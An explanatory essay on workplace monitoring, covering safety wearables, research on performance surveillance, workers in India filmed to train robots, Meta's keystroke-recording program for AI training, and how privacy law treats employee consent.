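*Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health* (Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies and found that wearable devices are good at detecting awkward postures, fatigue, heat stress and falls. Several studies of exoskeletons, which take some of the load off a worker's muscles, also found less strain, though the results varied and some exoskeletons may affect balance. But most of the research was short or took place in controlled settings, and it did not consistently show a lasting drop in accidents. The studies also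 differed too much to combine their results statistically.

Part of the problem is that accidents are rare. Suppose 3 in 100 warehouse workers are injured each year and a device would prevent a quarter of those injuries. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need to follow about 7,100 workers with the device and 7,100 without it for a year. But they can test in an afternoon whether a sensor recognizes bad posture, using twenty volunteers who bend when asked. So the lack of evidence that the devices prevent injuries doesn't show that they fail to.

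But an accurate sensor can still leave people just as likely to get hurt. Nordqvist (2026), in *Workplace wearables*, points out that if many employees bend awkwardly at the same workstation, repeatedly warning each of them may not fix the real problem. Dolores probably already knows that lifting a grown man by herself is bad for her back. She needs a hoist or a second aide, both of which cost much more than a wristband.

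Workers also have to be willing to wear safety devices. Mendes and colleagues report widespread concern that employers will use them to measure downtime or productivity. The Canadian Union of Public Employees warns in its fact sheet *Wearable tracking and biometric monitoring* that after an injury, an employer could use the data to argue that the worker's own fatigue caused the accident, or that she didn't follow the safe procedure. The union doesn't cite any cases, and the same data might help the worker, since a log of forty heavy lifts in one shift is good evidence of overwork. But her employer holds the log and is more likely to bring it up when it helps the employer.

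A wristband could warn Dolores by vibrating, without storing data or sending it to anyone. Nordqvist describes similar advice from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which recommends the least intrusive means that will achieve the aim. The employer would lose pooled data that can show which workstation needs a redesign. A warehouse could still learn this by counting alerts for each bench without recording names. Such counts wouldn't be anonymous for Dolores, because she is the only person who lifts Mr. Pruitt.

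### Recording to judge the work

Employers have understandable reasons to monitor performance. They pay for work they often can't see, and people who work hard may resent colleagues who don't. Most employers presumably also expect employees to get more done when they are monitored.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring raised stress, whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes toward their jobs when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

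In another meta-analysis from the same year, Siegel, König and Lazar found a small correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, which means monitoring accounts for only about 1 percent of the differences in stress between people. The average effect on performance is roughly zero, but monitoring could still improve performance in some jobs and worsen it in others. A parcel sorter's output, for example, is much easier to count than most of what makes a good nurse. Some employers monitor for reasons other than improving performance, such as catching claims for visits that never took place.

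People may respond differently to being monitored by a machine than by a person. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with a total of 1,195 people. In two of them, participants came up with ideas, and those monitored by an algorithm did worse than those monitored by a person. In another, 814 people imagined working in a call center. They felt they had less autonomy under an algorithm and were more inclined to resist it, but both effects were weaker when the algorithm was meant to help them improve rather than evaluate them. Because these experiments used short tasks and an imaginary job, they can't show how people feel after a year of such monitoring.

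A camera that makes mistakes gives people a reason to work around it. For the Motherboard article *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021), Lauren Kaori Gurley interviewed delivery drivers whose vans had AI cameras. They complained that the system marked them down for glancing at a side mirror, or for following too closely when another car had cut in front of them. These marks could cost a driver a bonus. Drivers therefore have a reason to check their mirrors less often, although the company installed the cameras to make driving safer.

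### Filming people's hands

Dolores's employer has some reason to care whether a safety device or a performance score works in her job. When a company records her to train a machine, the benefit goes elsewhere, and perhaps nobody involved cares whether her own work gets better or worse.

Robots can weld and spray paint, but they have trouble with tasks like stitching cloth or feeling for a phone in a handbag. Developers can teach a robot by having a person steer it remotely, which is slow and expensive, or by using simulations, in which cloth doesn't behave quite like real cloth. Many are therefore buying *egocentric data*, which is video of people's hands from cameras worn on their heads. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), first published by openDemocracy, cites an estimate that robotics labs may spend over $1.5 billion in three years on 100 million to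 a billion hours of it. At $1.5 billion, that would be $1.50 to $15 an hour.

Some people take this work gladly. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, who straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes in her kitchen in Chennai. A data company called Objectways pays her 250 rupees, a little over two dollars, for each hour of video. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked. When she isn't recording properly, the device "blares 'hands not detected'", so she has to keep her hands in view of the camera as she slices, which closely fits Agre's account of capture.

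Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, does similar work in an Objectways studio with fake apartment rooms. She films herself for six hours a day, in about 90 four-minute recordings. She often folds a towel, and has done so on nearly every part of the bed. The company changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming to give its clients some variety. She called the job "tolerable" but said she feels as if she is always wearing a camera.

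DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers now wear cameras and that AI companies buy the footage. Workers at two garment factories in Delhi wore them for about two weeks in March and April 2026, on much worse terms than Sriramyachandra's. The India Forum's account is based on interviews with 20 of these workers, with all names changed.

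Nobody told these workers what the cameras were really for. At one factory, human resources staff said that clients would see the quality of the clothes and order more, which would lead to pay rises. A manager there, whom senior management hadn't told either, said the footage was for training future workers. A young tailor, Ankush Yadav, suspected it was for AI. He and his friends opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips that showed their hands and recorded everything they had said.

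Egolab.AI, the startup behind the cameras, told factory owners in its sales pitch that workers "opt in voluntarily" and can withdraw at any time. Veena Devi repeatedly took her camera off because it hurt her head, but her supervisor kept telling her to put it back on. The company also says it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. Yadav heard voices on the card, but the company may edit the recordings later. He had no way to check.

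In return, each worker got a carton of mango drink. At Objectways' rate for home video, a worker would have earned 24,000 rupees for two six-day weeks of eight-hour shifts. A tailor at one of the factories earned 15,108 rupees a month sewing. Nobody wore the camera for a full shift, but even a third of those hours would have earned him more than half his monthly wage.

### One recording, two uses

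The factories were not paying for the cameras, and Egolab offered their owners free "AI-powered efficiency reports" based on the same footage, so the workers training a robot were also being assessed. One sample report included a warning that 51 percent of idle time was "socialising" and that workers from different stations had gathered near the wearer of camera 02 between 2:00 and 3:30.

A camera can show that people gathered but not why. Arun Ram, one of the workers in Delhi, is a master tailor who stitches the prototype that the other tailors copy. If six of them stood around his machine to see how he set a collar, software could easily classify the time as idle. An owner who then moved the tailors apart would lose some of the practical knowledge that made the footage worth buying.

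The workers couldn't openly refuse, so many refused quietly. They took the cameras off to go to the toilet and didn't put them back on, or kept removing them so that the footage would be useless. A manager said "not even one worker wore it all eight hours." After two weeks, the trial stopped without explanation. At the other factory, more than a thousand workers had refused to go in one morning during a wage dispute, and the recording lasted only a day or two after they returned. The cameras were a side issue in that dispute, but a supervisor may find it harder to insist on a headset just after a strike. The factory owners and the startup didn't respond to openDemocracy's questions, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the refusals ended the trial.

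The companies argue that robots will free people for better work. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, told AFP that machines should take over some jobs "so humans can go and do better things". Manish Agarwal, who runs another data company, imagines a welder in India managing a robot in Prague. This could happen, but a tailor who loses his job to a robot has no particular claim to the new job, and one manager may be enough for many robots.

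Ponni, who is 55 and makes flower garlands by a road in Bengaluru, has accepted money to film her work. She expects the consequences to fall on the next generation, which limits what any one person's consent can settle. If footage from 1,000 garland makers is enough to train a robot, each of them can reasonably take the money, because somebody else would get it if they refused. As a group, they might still prefer that nobody had agreed, but they would need to bargain together to act on that, and people who work alone by a road seldom can.

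### Meta's recording program

In April 2026, Meta asked something similar of its office staff. Its Model Capability Initiative recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the work computers of employees in the United States, and took occasional screenshots. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a memo inviting staff to help the company's models "simply by doing their daily work".

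Meta wanted to build AI agents that could use a computer as people do, but its models were still poor at things like choosing from drop-down menus. It wanted to record people using menus so that software could learn to use them, as Dolores had to learn to use her agency's menu.

Meta said that it would use the recordings only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance, and that safeguards protected sensitive content, but it didn't explain what it would leave out. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when staff asked questions, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, advised them not to check personal email at work if they were worried. When somebody asked how to opt out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

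Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the program at a company meeting by saying that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things", according to *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. That is a fair reason to want recordings of Meta's engineers, but it doesn't explain why they had to take part. Companies have usually gathered such data from volunteers, some of them paid, according to a WIRED article that ataraxya reposted on a forum. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, adds that OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from earlier jobs.

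Volunteers might behave less naturally or differ from other employees, so compulsory recording could produce better data. The cost of paying volunteers is a weaker justification. If Meta paid 10,000 employees $50 a day for 250 working days, it would spend $125 million, less than 0.1% of the $135 billion it expected to invest in 2026.

Staff organized a petition complaining that employees who asked which privacy reviews had taken place were given no completed reviews, according to the copy in reasonableklout's post, *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. Bosworth had told employees that the project passed a privacy review. Both statements could be true if the company did the review but did not share it with them.

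The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that after 1,500 people had signed, Meta let employees pause the recording, but only for 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. A pause is more useful to an employee who knows she is about to open her bank account than to one who unexpectedly gets a message from a colleague about his divorce.

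Then a Meta engineer found that anyone inside the company could access databases of the recordings. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* quotes Meta as saying that it had no sign of improper access and was pausing the program to investigate. The lapse weakened the promise about performance reviews in particular, because for a time managers could apparently have opened the recordings they weren't supposed to use to judge people.

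Meta's program was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then more than 1,800 people had signed the petition. Meta said it had not permanently cancelled the program, but that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the data it had already collected. If it did, people who opt out later can't easily have their data removed from those models.

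### What the law asks of employers

European law is skeptical of consent at work. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, consent counts only if a person gives it freely, and the regulation warns against relying on it where one side has much more power. British guidance is similar. As Nordqvist summarizes it, consent is rarely appropriate in employment unless declining has no bad consequences, and a signature on a form doesn't settle the matter. Employers instead have to show that their monitoring is necessary and proportionate. (The British regulator is reviewing this guidance after a change in the law.)

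That test gives different results for the three purposes. A gas monitor should pass easily, because nothing less intrusive would warn the worker in time. A company that wants to record every keystroke to train a model has to explain why it couldn't use volunteers instead. In Platformer's view, European privacy law and worker protections prevented Meta from running its program in Europe. Some of these protections are collective. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which is elected by employees, before it introduces technology to monitor their behavior or performance.

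American employers have much more freedom to monitor the devices they provide. According to News Times' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026), Meta staff's petition and pamphlets cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects workers who organize to improve their conditions. The law makes it harder for a company to punish people for objecting together. This may be more useful to them than a right to object alone, but it doesn't entitle anyone to switch off the software.

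India passed a data protection law in 2023, but most of its privacy provisions, including those on consent, don't take effect until mid-2027. Even then, the law may not help the Delhi tailors much, because it allows some use of personal data "for the purposes of employment" without consent. A factory owner could argue that this covers efficiency reports. The argument would be much weaker for giving footage to a startup that wants to train robots, since the tailors can do their jobs without that.

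### When saying no costs a job

One way to judge whether a person has a real choice is by what she would lose if she refused. If Sriramyachandra stops filming, she goes back to slicing mangoes without pay, as she did before the company's offer. A tailor in Delhi who refused could have risked a job he already had. By this test, only she has a real choice, although both of them need the money.

The test becomes less useful as recording becomes normal. Suppose every garment factory in Delhi hires new workers on contracts that require a head camera. Someone who refuses loses nothing she had, because she never had the job. Formally, the factories have made her an offer, as Objectways did to Sriramyachandra. But if she can't find sewing work without a camera, her agreement shows very little about whether she minds being recorded. The number of employers who offer the same work without recording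 therefore matters at least as much as the wording of the contract.

Meta's promise of an optional program raises a smaller version of this problem. If managers can see who has joined, and the company is planning layoffs, some people will join because they are afraid not to. The company could reduce this pressure by hiding the list from managers and paying participants, which would give people a reason to join other than fear.

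Consent to being recorded covers only the person who gives it, even when the choice is free. If 30 percent of Meta's employees agree to let the company record their screens, a chat among five employees picked at random has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one person who is recording. Someone who opts out can keep her own screen private, but most of what she writes to groups of colleagues will still be recorded. Dolores has a worse version of this problem. She could agree to wear a head camera for good pay, knowing exactly what it was for, but her consent wouldn't cover Mr. Pruitt, whom the camera would film in the shower.
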